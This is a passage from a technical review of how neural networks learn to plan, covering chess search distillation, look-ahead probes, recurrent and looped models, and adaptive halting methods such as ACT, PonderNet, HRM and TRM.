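Miłosz and colleagues argue that imitating a search is the wrong way to train a network to play without one. The search's visit counts only approximately indicate which move gives a player without search the best chance of winning. The training games also come from players that search, so the network sees too few of the positions it reaches when it plays on its own. Anthony and colleagues had already addressed the second problem by adding positions from the apprentice network's games.

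Miłosz and colleagues continued training the released Chessformer network by self-play without search, rewarding it for game results. A penalty kept it from abandoning moves that the original network rated highly. The best version gained about 17 ± 8 Elo and solved 94.7% of puzzles, up from 93.9%. The researchers caution that the Elo gain is probably somewhat inflated because it is the largest from the many settings they tried. At least with this method, most of the network's strength still came from imitation.

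A version trained on puzzles alone solved 96.8% of them but was about 258 Elo weaker in games. Puzzle scores are therefore a poor measure of playing strength, which weakens the comparison between a searchless transformer and AlphaZero with 400 simulations.

Another approach adds search back to a distilled model. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz and colleagues (2024) trained language models on move evaluations, including 54.3 billion for chess. In external planning, the model guides a separate MCTS program. In internal planning, the model learns to write out a search tree as text before choosing a move. Because the designers supplied the form of this search, internal planning isn't evidence that training discovers search unaided. Schultz and colleagues consider Ruoss and colleagues' network a remarkably good approximation of Stockfish,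 but say that perfect distillation remains out of reach.

### Stored patterns or look-ahead

As with the DRC, high scores do not show whether the network has stored an enormous number of patterns that link features of a position to good moves, works out some future moves in its layers before it outputs one, or does both.

Some of the policy network's skills look more like pattern recognition than search. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, show a position in which their network found the only drawing move by recognising a fortress, a setup that the stronger side can't break. Looking a few moves ahead would not show that the position is a draw, because nothing decisive happens in those moves.

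Checkmate puzzles seem to offer a test of look-ahead, since their solutions have a known length. Miłosz and colleagues measured the released Chessformer network on them:

| Moves to checkmate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

The decline might mean that the network can look only a few moves ahead, but longer puzzles also give it more chances to fail. A player who is right 90% of the time at each step would solve only 59% of five-step puzzles. Long combinations are probably also rarer in the training data, so a network that relied on patterns would show a similar decline.

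Better tests would use positions unlike any in training, where stored patterns should help less, or check whether adding layers lets a network find longer solutions. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) takes the first approach with a searchless transformer trained on Stockfish's choices, and concludes that the transformer can combine what it has learned in unfamiliar situations. This is evidence against simple memorisation, but a network could combine known rules without calculating future moves. The most direct test, which researchers used on the DRC, is to find a representation of future moves in the network, change it, and see whether the present move changes accordingly.

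*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) examined the internal representations of Leela's policy network, without its external search, and found evidence of look-ahead in certain positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports evidence that the network processes positions up to seven moves ahead, but finds that this look-ahead depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned preferences can override the look-ahead in the same network.

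Miłosz and colleagues describe a similar finding by Sandmann and colleagues. On some puzzles, the middle layers of a Leela network identified the winning move, but the final layer replaced it with a safer one. Adjusting the network's activations to counter this preference restored most of the suppressed wins. In 71% of the puzzles that the larger Chessformer network failed, the correct move was its second choice. A wrong answer from such a network is therefore weak evidence that its layers didn't look ahead.

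## Repeating one layer: recurrent depth without a planning algorithm

Distillation gives a network a search to copy but leaves its depth fixed, so a puzzle that needs ten times as many steps gets no more layers. A network with recurrent depth applies the same layers repeatedly. The designer builds in only this repetition, with no model, values or rule for comparing actions, so training has to find a step that is useful to repeat.

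### Why depth has to grow with the problem

A network can't compute more successive rounds than it has layers. If an algorithm needs more rounds as the problem grows, the network can run it only on problems up to a certain size, whatever its weights.

Prefix sums are a simple example. The input is a string of bits, and each output bit says whether the number of 1s so far is odd, so 1, 0, 1, 1 becomes 1, 1, 0, 1. Changing the first bit flips every bit of the output. After 68 layers with filters three positions wide, the output at position 100 still can't depend on the first 31 bits, so the network can't compute it reliably. Parallel algorithms that combine bits in pairs need only about nine rounds for 512 bits, but that number also grows with the length of the string.

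Repetition removes this limit because the number of rounds can be chosen after the network is built. The network in Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, repeats a block of four convolutional layers and has four more layers around it. Ten repetitions give 44 layers and 25 give 104, with the same weights.

Adding depth without repeating a layer does not have the same effect. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained ordinary feedforward networks of 132, 264 and 528 layers on 32-bit strings. All of them fitted the training data well, but the best score was 53% on 40-bit strings and 27% on 44-bit strings, and neither came from the deepest network. Nothing in training makes the separate layers learn steps that are useful for longer problems, whereas a layer with shared weights has to help each time it is repeated.

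### Training on easy problems, testing on hard ones

Schwarzschild and colleagues trained their "deep thinking" networks on easy problems of three kinds and tested them on harder ones:

- **Prefix sums.** They trained on 10,000 strings of 32 bits and tested on strings of 40 and 44 bits.
- **Mazes.** They trained on 50,000 mazes of 9×9 pixels and tested on 10,000 mazes of 13×13. The network sees the maze as an image and has to mark every pixel on the path.
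- **Chess puzzles.** They trained on 600,000 puzzles with difficulty ratings below 1,385 and tested on 100,000 harder ones. The network has to mark the squares where the best move starts and ends.

The correct answers cover only the finished solution, so the network has to work out the intermediate steps for itself.

At equal depth, the recurrent networks were only slightly better than feedforward ones. With 44 layers, they solved 29.7% of the 13×13 mazes, while the feedforward networks solved 22.5%. Running the recurrent networks for more iterations than in training helped more. Those trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger mazes, and five more iterations raised this to over 70%. On the longer bit strings, extra iterations raised the score above 90%. The gains in chess were modest.

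The team also looked at the answer each network would have given after each iteration. On prefix sums, a network settled the early bits first and moved down the string, much like a simple program that reads left to right. On a maze, a network's fourth answer showed two routes leaving one of the endpoints, and its seventh showed only the correct path. By the ninth iteration, a few pixels were wrong again.

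### When extra iterations ruin the answer

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), an overlapping team, found in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* that this last problem gets much worse over longer runs. They call it overthinking. Accuracy rises as the network iterates, then falls, sometimes to zero. On 13×13 mazes, the original design's accuracy peaked at 86% after about 40 iterations and then declined.

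Two weaknesses in the design explain this. The network received the problem only at the start, so an error in its memory could permanently destroy information about the problem. Training also checked the answer only after a fixed number of iterations, usually 30, so nothing trained the network to keep a correct answer in later iterations.

The cure for the lost information is "recall". If $\phi_k$ is the network's memory after iteration $k$, $x$ the original problem and $r$ the repeated block, the update changes from $\phi_k=r(\phi_{k-1})$ to

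$$\phi_k=r([\phi_{k-1},\,x])$$

where the brackets mean that the network receives both inputs side by side. An extra convolutional layer shrinks the combined input back to the size of the memory, so each iteration now has five layers.

A "progressive loss" stops the network from learning behaviour that works only at a particular iteration. For each batch, with a maximum of 30 iterations:

1. Choose a random number $n$, say 12, and run the network for 12 iterations without recording gradients.
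2. Choose a random number $k$ of further iterations, say 9, with $n+k$ at most 30.
3. Treat the memory after iteration 12 as a new starting point, and train the network to give the right answer 9 iterations later.
4. Add the ordinary error after a full run of 30 iterations, so that the total is $(1-\alpha)\mathcal{L}_{30}+\alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}}$.

Because the starting point varies, the network can't detect how many iterations have passed, so it has to learn a step that improves any partial answer it receives. The best weight $\alpha$ was 1 for prefix sums, 0.5 for chess and 0.01 for mazes.

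Bansal and colleagues then made the tests much harder. They still trained on 32-bit strings, 9×9 mazes and the easiest 600,000 chess puzzles. The feedforward networks were as deep as a recurrent network run for 30 iterations. The table gives peak accuracy.

| Network | 512-bit strings | 59×59 mazes | Next 100,000 chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 0% | 0% | 61.2% |
| Recurrent | 0% | 0% | 78.8% |
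| Recurrent, progressive loss | 11.3% | 0% | 82.3% |
| Recurrent, recall | 96.2% | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| Recurrent, recall and progressive loss | 97.1% | 97.3% | 82.7% |

These averages leave out training runs that solved less than 99% of the training problems. This cutoff removed about half of the chess networks and one in five of the maze networks with recall, so training was less reliable than the scores suggest.

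Recall accounted for most of the improvement on strings and mazes. On strings, the progressive loss mainly cut the number of iterations needed to reach the best score, from 466 to 237. On mazes, it raised the average score and reduced the spread between runs from 15 percentage points to less than one.

The best networks also solved much larger mazes, including 74 of 100 at 201×201 pixels. Of the 26 failures, 20 had a single wrong pixel. One network solved an 801×801 maze with a computation about 100,000 layers deep. In chess, both fixes still helped on much harder puzzles, but neither could raise accuracy past a certain ceiling. A harder maze needs more repetitions of the same local step, whereas a harder chess puzzle may need knowledge that the networks didn't learn from the easy ones.

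After 50 iterations on one maze, Bansal and colleagues also replaced the networks' memory with the memory from a different maze. Networks with recall then solved the maze in the input in at least 97% of cases, while networks without recall solved none. A network with recall therefore keeps correcting its memory to match the problem in the input.

### What the maze network learned

Each 9×9 training maze has 5×5 cells, because the pixel count includes the walls. A network that trains on 25 cells and then solves mazes with thousands must have learned a rule that works at any size. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues tried to identify that rule in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024).

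Their best candidate is dead-end filling. As *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) explains, a dead end has only one passage to the rest of the maze, so removing it leaves the solution intact and may turn its neighbour into a new dead end. Suppose the path runs S, a, b, G, and a side corridor c, d leaves from b. The algorithm fills in d, then c, which has become a dead end, leaving only the path. Each step uses only a cell and its neighbours, which suits a small convolution.

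Dead-end filling works whenever the maze has no loops, and the training mazes had none. In a maze with a loop, every cell on the loop has at least two open neighbours, so dead-end filling never removes it and the answer contains both routes. Knutson and colleagues tested a network released by Bansal and colleagues on 143,000 mazes of many sizes, with and without loops. Its output matched that of dead-end filling in 98.8% of them, including mazes where dead-end filling gives the wrong answer. Iterating beyond 30 steps didn't help on mazes with loops.

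The network's behaviour doesn't match dead-end filling perfectly. In training, the start always lay at a dead end. When Knutson and colleagues allowed the start to have several open neighbours, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling would still have solved them. They conclude that the network learned the algorithm only approximately. They also suggest goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns an aim that coincides with the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. The network seems to have learned to remove side branches, which is the same as finding the shortest path only when there is a single path.

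Adding a few mazes with loops to the training set greatly improved overall accuracy, but the retrained networks became worse at larger mazes, and the researchers could no longer match them to any algorithm. Gradient descent produced a scalable method when a very simple one fitted the data, but a less scalable mixture when the data required something more complicated.

Bansal and colleagues described their networks as converging to a fixed point, a memory state that further iterations leave unchanged. But Knutson and colleagues found that in 98 of 100 mazes of 59×59 pixels, the memory ended up alternating between two states, though the answers were correct. A network that another team trained to reach a fixed point always did so but was less accurate on the largest mazes.

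### What a value iteration network would add

Dead-end filling is an algorithm, but it isn't planning in the sense used here, because it never estimates how good a route is or compares routes. A VIN makes that comparison in every sweep. In a maze with two routes, exact value iteration gives the shorter one a higher value, even if training never included such a maze. Value iteration also gives a best move for every cell, while dead-end filling gives a single path. The VIN's planning structure therefore supplies the ability to compare routes, which training on loop-free mazes doesn't require a network to learn.

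A VIN already has recall, since it feeds the reward map into every repetition. Because the problem is an input at every step, exact value iteration can start from any initial guess, and a deep thinking network can recover from a swapped memory. The GPPN lacks this input, which might have contributed to its collapse on long paths, although there are other possible causes.

The generic design is easier to train than the plain VIN at similar depth. Thirty iterations with recall come to 154 layers, and most of these networks trained almost perfectly, while the plain VIN failed almost completely at 150 layers. The comparison is rough because the mazes and training signals differed. One possible reason for the difference is that the deep thinking block has shortcut connections and no maximum over actions to restrict the gradient.

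The planning structure alone also doesn't make a network work on larger problems than it trained on, as the VIN's fixed wall penalty shows. A value iteration layer with cell-dependent transitions, as in MVProp or DT-VIN, would avoid that problem and still choose correctly between routes, which makes it the better design for a maze. It would not help with prefix sums, which have no states, actions or rewards for the layer to use.

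### Looped language models

Researchers have since applied the same idea to language models, which are usually transformers. Each transformer layer lets each word draw on the words before it. A standard model uses the same number of layers for every word, so it can do more computation only by writing out intermediate steps, known as chain of thought. A looped model can instead repeat some of its layers before producing the next word.

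Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built one with 3.5 billion weights and trained it on about 800 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Two layers encode the text as $e$, a core block $R$ of four layers repeats $r$ times, and two final layers produce the prediction. The core starts from a random state $s_0$ and computes

$$s_i=R(e,\,s_{i-1}),\qquad i=1,\dots,r$$

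With $r=32$, the model is 132 layers deep. Geiping and colleagues feed the input $e$ into every step, an idea they took from the deep thinking networks. During training, they varied the number of iterations randomly, averaging about 32, and sent gradients back through only the last eight.

A model with a loop may not learn to use it. In Geiping and colleagues' first large run, the model's internal states became the same for every word. In the next, the predictions were equally good after 1 iteration and after 32, because the model had learned early on to ignore the incoming state. The team fixed this by lowering the learning rate and rearranging the normalisation layers, which control the size of the activations. They also tried giving the block the step number, but the resulting models couldn't work beyond their training depth. This fits the reasoning behind the progressive loss, although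 *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a looped transformer that receives the step number.

The trained model's scores on three sets of science questions show that it depended heavily on its loops. ARC consists of school exam questions, and SciQ mostly tests recall of facts. Random guessing scores 25%.

| Iterations | ARC, easy set | ARC, hard set | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.9% | 24.1% | 47.1% |
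| 4 | 57.2% | 23.0% | 84.8% |
| 8 | 66.1% | 32.5% | 91.5% |
| 16 | 68.4% | 34.4% | 93.6% |
| 32 | 69.9% | 38.2% | 93.5% |

Accuracy on factual recall levelled off after about eight iterations, while accuracy on the harder questions was still improving at 32. In a separate test on the hard ARC set, accuracy stopped rising after 8 to 12 iterations with no worked examples in the prompt, after about 20 with one example, and after about 32 with 25 to 50.

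For comparison, Geiping and colleagues trained the same network with a single pass through the core. After 180 billion tokens, the looped version solved 9.0% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and the single-pass version solved 1.8%. On ARC's hard set, the gap was only two points. The looped model does far more computation per word, so the comparison shows that extra computation is useful, but not that repeating layers is better than adding new ones.

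### Fewer weights for the same result

The Ouro models in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) run through their whole stack of layers four times. The smaller model has 1.4 billion weights and 24 layers, so four passes make it 96 layers deep. The larger has 2.6 billion weights and 48 layers. Zhu and colleagues began with eight loops but cut the number to four because the training error kept spiking.

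| Test | Ouro, 1.4 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion | Ouro, 2.6 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.4% | 73.2% | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 78.9% | 72.9% | 81.6% | 83.1% |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 82.4% | 59.6% | 90.9% | 62.3% |

The Qwen3 models are ordinary transformers from Alibaba, trained on different data with more than four times as many tokens, so the table can't separate the effect of looping from that of the data. Four loops of a 1.4-billion-weight model take about as much computation per word as one pass through a 5.6-billion-weight model, but use fewer weights and less memory.

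In controlled experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits of factual knowledge per weight, but the looped models were much better at tasks that combine several facts. Geiping and colleagues saw something similar with their model, whose score on a science quiz rose from 38% to 49% when they supplied a relevant fact with each question.

Recent work on larger models supports this. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, studied looped models that activate only some of their weights for each word. With the same amount of training computation, such a model matched an ordinary one about twice its size on reasoning tests.

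*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that every extra loop is another full pass through the repeated block, which adds to the delay for each word. Standard implementations also store separate records of the earlier words for every loop, so memory use grows with the number of loops. This growth may be avoidable, since Geiping and colleagues kept the records of only four loops and saw no loss on a conversation test.

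Looped language models can also overthink, failing when they run too long. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that many of them settle into a fixed cycle, in which each layer returns to the same state on every loop, and that feeding in the input at each step helps to produce this stability. Each loop repeats the stages of processing that an ordinary model spreads over its whole depth. The unstable models broke down when run for more loops than they had trained with.

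### Refining one answer or comparing several

The clearest evidence about what the loops compute comes from small puzzles. In *Inside the Loop* (2026), a transformer has to follow a chain of items, each pointing to the next, and report where it ends up after a given number of hops. Most looped models took about one hop per loop when they had enough loops, and several hops per loop when they didn't. Linear probes could read the intermediate positions from the activations, and replacing those activations showed that the model used the positions. Untied models of the same depth, with eight times as many weights, failed under identical training and succeeded only with a lower learning rate or with supervision of their intermediate layers.

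*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) tested a similar eight-step walk and found that the same model advanced one node per loop on some walks and two on others. The answer stayed the same when the model ran for extra loops.

The model does compute step by step, and training supervised only the final answer. But each item in these puzzles has exactly one successor, so the model never has to choose. It simulates a single future, much as the Predictron traced a walk under a fixed policy. Another well-understood case is closer to refining a single estimate. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Gatmiry and colleagues that a looped transformer trained to fit a line to examples in its prompt performs one step of gradient descent per loop.

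The deep thinking networks come closest to showing several candidates. On one chess puzzle, the network of Schwarzschild and colleagues at first spread its confidence over several squares for a rook and a possible check by the queen. It then settled on the rook, and later on the rook's destination. The team examined only the outputs, so the network may have been comparing consequences or just sharpening its guesses. The two routes in the maze example are no better as evidence, because a side branch that dead-end filling has not yet removed would look exactly like a second candidate.

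Geiping and colleagues hope, but do not claim, that repeated computation lets a model explore many directions at once. None of these studies reports a loop that generates several futures and chooses between them, which the DRC does at least for the route of a single box. The pointer puzzles couldn't have revealed one because they contain no alternatives. Mazes with loops do contain alternative routes, and the best-understood network kept both routes in those mazes.

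## Deciding when to stop: adaptive computation

A network that repeats one layer can run for as long as a problem needs, but something has to decide when to stop. The published scores for the deep thinking networks are the highest reached at any iteration, which researchers found by checking the answers after each one. Among classical planning algorithms, value iteration can stop when another sweep changes nothing, and breadth-first search stops when it reaches the goal, so both take more steps when the goal is farther away. Training a network to do this is awkward because the number of steps is a whole number, and gradient descent can't change 3 steps to 3.01.

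### Adaptive Computation Time

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked around this by giving a recurrent network one extra output, called the halting unit. For each input, the network repeats its update, and after step $n$ the halting unit outputs a number $h^n$ between 0 and 1. The network stops at the first step $N$ where these numbers add up to at least 0.99. Each step then gets a weight:

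$$p^n=h^n\ \text{ for } n<N,\qquad p^N=R=1-\sum_{n<N}h^n$$

The remainder $R$ makes the weights add up to 1. The network's answer is the weighted average of its outputs from every step, and it carries forward the same average of its states. Suppose the network takes three steps:

| Step | Halting unit | Running total | Weight | Output | Weight × output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
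| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

The answer is 0.59. Averaging lets gradients reach every step, but it assumes that a blend of several states is also a sensible state. Graves argues that neural representations behave roughly linearly, and that training tends to put nearly all the weight on one step anyway.

Without a penalty for time, a network would run as long as it could to avoid errors. Adaptive Computation Time (ACT) therefore adds $\tau(N+R)$ to the training error for each input, where $\tau$ is the time penalty. If $N+R$ is 3.3, a $\tau$ of 0.01 adds 0.033.

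Training treats $N$ as fixed and reduces only $R$, by raising the earlier halting values. If the second value rises from 0.5 to 0.78, the cost falls smoothly from 3.3 to 3.02. At 0.79 the running total reaches 0.99 after two steps, so the network skips the third step and the cost drops to 2.8. The gradient does not include this drop, although the penalty is meant to reduce the number of steps.

### Did the networks spend more steps on harder inputs?

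Graves tested ACT on four artificial tasks, training 20 networks for each value of the penalty.

| Task | Effect on errors | Steps taken as difficulty rose |
|---|---|---|
| Is the number of 1s odd? (1 to 64 active entries) | From almost 40% to under 5%, for penalties up to 0.03 | Roughly linear in the number of entries, at intermediate penalties |
| Chains of 1 to 10 logic gates | From about 20% to almost zero, for penalties up to 0.01 | Gradual rise from 5 to 10 gates, but some networks took over 10 steps for a single gate |
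| Adding numbers of 1 to 5 digits | Solved at every penalty tried | Roughly linear, with about one step per digit in the most efficient networks |
| Sorting 2 to 15 numbers | From about 12% to about 6% at the best penalty | Growth slower than linear in the better networks |

The number of steps matches the task's needs most clearly in long addition, which takes about one operation per digit. On the logic task, the network also used steps it didn't need. On Wikipedia text, ACT hardly improved predictions, but the network used more steps at spaces and still more at commas and full stops. It didn't use extra steps on random ID numbers, where more computation couldn't help.

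The network without ACT took only one step per input, so on the task of counting 1s it had a single hidden layer. Much of the gain may therefore have come from taking extra steps rather than from letting the network choose how many to take. A control that always took, say, ten steps would have separated these two effects.

The results also depended heavily on the penalty, which Graves lists as a weakness, and the step count tracked difficulty well only when the penalty was suitable. When he set it too high on the counting task, the networks took about the same number of steps for every input, and their errors rose sharply with difficulty. At some of the lowest settings, the number of steps jumped beyond about 32 entries.

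### PonderNet

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, treat stopping as a random event. After each step the network outputs $\lambda_n$, the probability of stopping now given that it has not stopped already. The probability of stopping at exactly step $n$ is

$$p_n=\lambda_n\prod_{j<n}(1-\lambda_j)$$

With the same three numbers as before, the network stops at step 1 with probability 0.2, at step 2 with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and at step 3 with probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. With probability 0.16 it continues. The Predictron uses the same formula to weight its depths, but it averages its predictions. PonderNet averages the errors of the predictions:

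$$L=\sum_n p_n\,\mathcal{L}(y,\hat y_n)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p_n\,\Vert\,p_G(\lambda_p)\right)$$

The network outputs only the prediction from the step where it stops, so each prediction $\hat y_n$ has to be right by itself. The second term pulls the stopping probabilities toward a geometric distribution, which has the same chance $\lambda_p$ of stopping at every step and an average of $1/\lambda_p$ steps. This discourages long runs but leaves every number of steps some probability, so training continues to include both short and long runs.

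The gradients are less biased than ACT's because every part of this loss changes smoothly with each $\lambda_n$. The expected number of steps, $\sum_n n\,p_n$, has an exact gradient. ACT has to differentiate the remainder in place of the number of steps, so its gradient is not the true gradient of its loss.

Graves had considered the same stopping probabilities in a footnote, but his networks learned to put a high probability on stopping at step 1, keep running, and make the later states so large that they dominated the average. This should not work in PonderNet, which does not average the states.

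On the counting task, PonderNet failed only with a prior of 0.9, which allows about one step on average. With a prior of ten steps, it learned to use about three. In the same study, ACT solved the task at only a few penalty settings, and its results varied widely between runs. These results are worse than Graves's, possibly because Banino and colleagues capped steps at 20 instead of 100 and used a higher learning rate.

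Banino and colleagues also trained on inputs with up to 48 active entries and tested on harder ones with 49 to 96. PonderNet's learned stopping rule raised the average number of steps from about three to five, and its answers were almost always right, while ACT did no better than guessing.

### Halting in transformers

*Universal Transformers* (2018) brought ACT to attention-based networks. The model repeats one transformer block, and each word position has its own halting unit. A position that stops copies its state forward while the others continue. On bAbI, a set of 20 types of simple reading questions, halting cut the average error from 0.47% to 0.29% with the larger training set and from 8.50% to 7.78% with the smaller one. Banino and colleagues applied their stopping rule to the same transformer and report that it needed 1,658 steps, compared with 10,161 for the original.

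Halting did not become standard. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) notes that later versions of the model tend to keep the repeated block and drop ACT.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Learned halting returned in 2025 in small puzzle-solving networks. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), by a team led by the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, introduced HRM, which consists of two four-layer transformers with 27 million weights in total. The low-level module updates its state at every step, using the puzzle and the high-level module's state. The high-level module updates only after every second low-level step. Wang and colleagues compare this with slow and fast processing in the brain.

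One pass, or segment, contains four low-level and two high-level updates, 24 layers in total. The network gives an answer after each segment and carries both states into the next, for up to 16 segments. Training computes a loss on each segment's answer but sends gradients back only through the last update of each module.

HRM learns when to stop by Q-learning. The reward for stopping is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Continuing has no immediate reward, and its target value is the higher of the two values estimated after the next segment. If the network estimates 0.7 for stopping and 0.8 for continuing, it continues. There is no time penalty to tune, because the network stops when continuing isn't estimated to improve its chance of being right.

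However, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) points out in *Less is More* that HRM uses halting only during training, where it averages fewer than two segments per Sudoku. It always runs 16 segments at test time, so its test scores do not come from stopping early. Halting during training leaves more time for new puzzles. When Jolicoeur-Martineau removed it from a related model, accuracy fell significantly, probably because the model spent too long on the same examples.

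### The Tiny Recursive Model

That related model, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), replaces both modules with one two-layer network. It keeps a current answer $y$ and a working state $z$, and uses the same weights $f$ to update both:

$$z\leftarrow f(x+y+z)\ \text{ six times},\qquad y\leftarrow f(y+z)\ \text{ once}$$

TRM does this three times per improvement step, which adds up to 42 layers per step, and takes up to 16 steps. Gradients pass through the entire last round. The halting output just estimates the probability that the current answer is correct.

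Jolicoeur-Martineau compared the models on three kinds of puzzle. The Sudoku set has 1,000 training puzzles and 423,000 test puzzles. A fast solving program backtracks from a wrong guess an average of 22 times per test puzzle. The mazes are 30×30 with shortest paths of more than 110 steps. In ARC puzzles, the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

| Network | Weights | Sudoku | Mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
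|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 27 million | 0% | 0% | 21.0% | 0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| TRM without attention | 5 million (Sudoku), 19 million (others) | 87.4% | 0% | 29.6% | 2.4% |

TRM's ARC scores were not records even then. *Less is More* lists 66.7% and 16.0% for the language model Grok 4, and frontier models have since scored far higher. TRM's results are notable because the model is small and was trained on few examples. The version without attention directly mixes information across a fixed set of positions, which works well for a Sudoku's 81 cells but fails completely on mazes.

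TRM scored 87.4% on Sudoku, and each of four changes, tested separately, lowered the score. Sending gradients through only the last updates, as HRM does, reduced it to 56.5%. Using a single state for both answer and notes gave 71.9%, and using seven states gave 77.6%. Using two separate networks instead of one gave 82.4%, so the division into a slow and a fast module hurt performance here. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes a successor that also drops the separate answer state and gives every update a shortcut to earlier information.

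The high-level state in HRM seems to hold the current answer. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) erased one state at a time during maze solving. Erasing the high-level state at the last step cut the share of valid paths by 38.5 percentage points, while erasing the low-level state at any single step cut it by at most 4.5 points.

### ARC Prize takes HRM apart

In August 2025, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC benchmark, tested HRM on hidden tasks. It reports in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* that HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 41% claimed on public tasks, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then varied the system's parts and tested it on the public tasks.

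| Change | Effect on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|
| An ordinary transformer of the same size in place of the two modules | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Two refinement loops instead of one | 13 points higher |
| Eight refinement loops instead of one | Score doubled |
| Learned halting in training instead of a fixed 16 loops | Better by a few points at most |
| Training only on examples from the tasks being tested | 31% instead of 41% |
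| 300 altered copies of each task instead of 1,000 | Almost no loss |

The refinement loop, in which the network reworks its own result, mattered much more than the hierarchy, and it helped mainly during training. On ARC, a model trained with 16 loops but allowed only one at test time scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one. Further loops at test time added much less, so training with repeated refinement mostly improved the network's single pass. Wang and colleagues also saw little benefit from extra test-time computation on ARC, but a strong benefit on Sudoku.

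The altered copies of each task (rotated, flipped or recoloured) mattered more in training than in the final vote among HRM's answers. HRM also identifies each task by a learned code, so it can't attempt a task that wasn't in its training data. ARC Prize describes this as using gradient descent to store a program for each task in the weights.

*Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025), a critique with nearly the same title as the original paper, replaced both modules with a single eight-layer module that updates at every step, and it performed about as well. TRM's ARC answers come from a vote over 1,000 altered copies of each task, and Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) object in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* that the original results leave unclear how much of its performance came from the architecture, computation at test time or information specific to each task.

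### Which Sudokus take longest

TRMs often need more than 16 steps to solve very hard Sudokus. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran trained TRMs on 1,000 of these puzzles for 512 steps instead of 16, with no further training. The share solved rose from 59.2% to 87.5% for a version with attention and from 74.4% to 91.9% for one without. Many of the failures at 16 steps were therefore puzzles the model had not finished solving. Once the attention version had solved a puzzle, it almost always kept the solution, and its state nearly stopped changing.

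Rated difficulty did not explain which puzzles took longest. The puzzles that the attention version never solved had a slightly lower median rating than the rest. All 1,000 came from a list of the hardest known puzzles, so the range may have been too narrow to show a relationship. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) tested two looped models with stopping rules on 42,023 Sudokus with a wider range of difficulty. On average, both models ran longer on puzzles with more blank cells and on puzzles that took a solver more backtracks.

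The match was much closer with a different measure of difficulty. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) graded each Sudoku by the number of rounds a simple solver needs when it fills in every forced cell each round. A network that repeatedly adjusts its activity until it settles took longer to solve puzzles that needed more rounds, with a correlation of 0.85. The number of repetitions seems to track the length of a chain of deductions better than the amount of guessing a puzzle requires.

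### Longer effort and comparing alternatives

A network can adjust how much it computes without comparing alternatives. Graves's networks did this on long addition, which, like the pointer puzzles given to looped models, involves no choice between alternatives. Learned stopping therefore meets one behavioural test of planning, as the DRC's gain from extra thinking time did, but does not show that the network is searching.

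Sudoku does offer alternatives, and Wang and colleagues thought HRM's intermediate answers looked like depth-first search, which follows one option and backtracks at a dead end. In mazes, HRM appeared to explore several paths at once. They based this on decoded examples and said that a definite account was beyond their scope. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) disputes the depth-first interpretation. HRM can settle into several stable states, some of them false solutions, and it usually stays in the first one it reaches, whereas a depth-first search would detect the broken rule in a false solution and backtrack.

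TRM behaves differently. Its state kept changing on the Sudokus it had not solved. Of the puzzles that the attention version solved late, 99.3% were solved at the step with the largest change in the answer state up to that point. The network may be trying one arrangement after another until one fits, which would be close to search, but nobody has shown that it compares them.

Krishna and colleagues took another TRM's four most likely digits for each blank cell and used an ordinary backtracking program to search for a combination that obeys the rules. This raised the share of solved puzzles by 22.3 percentage points. Running the same network for 512 steps raised it by about as much, 20.5 points, so more steps could replace a small explicit search on these puzzles.

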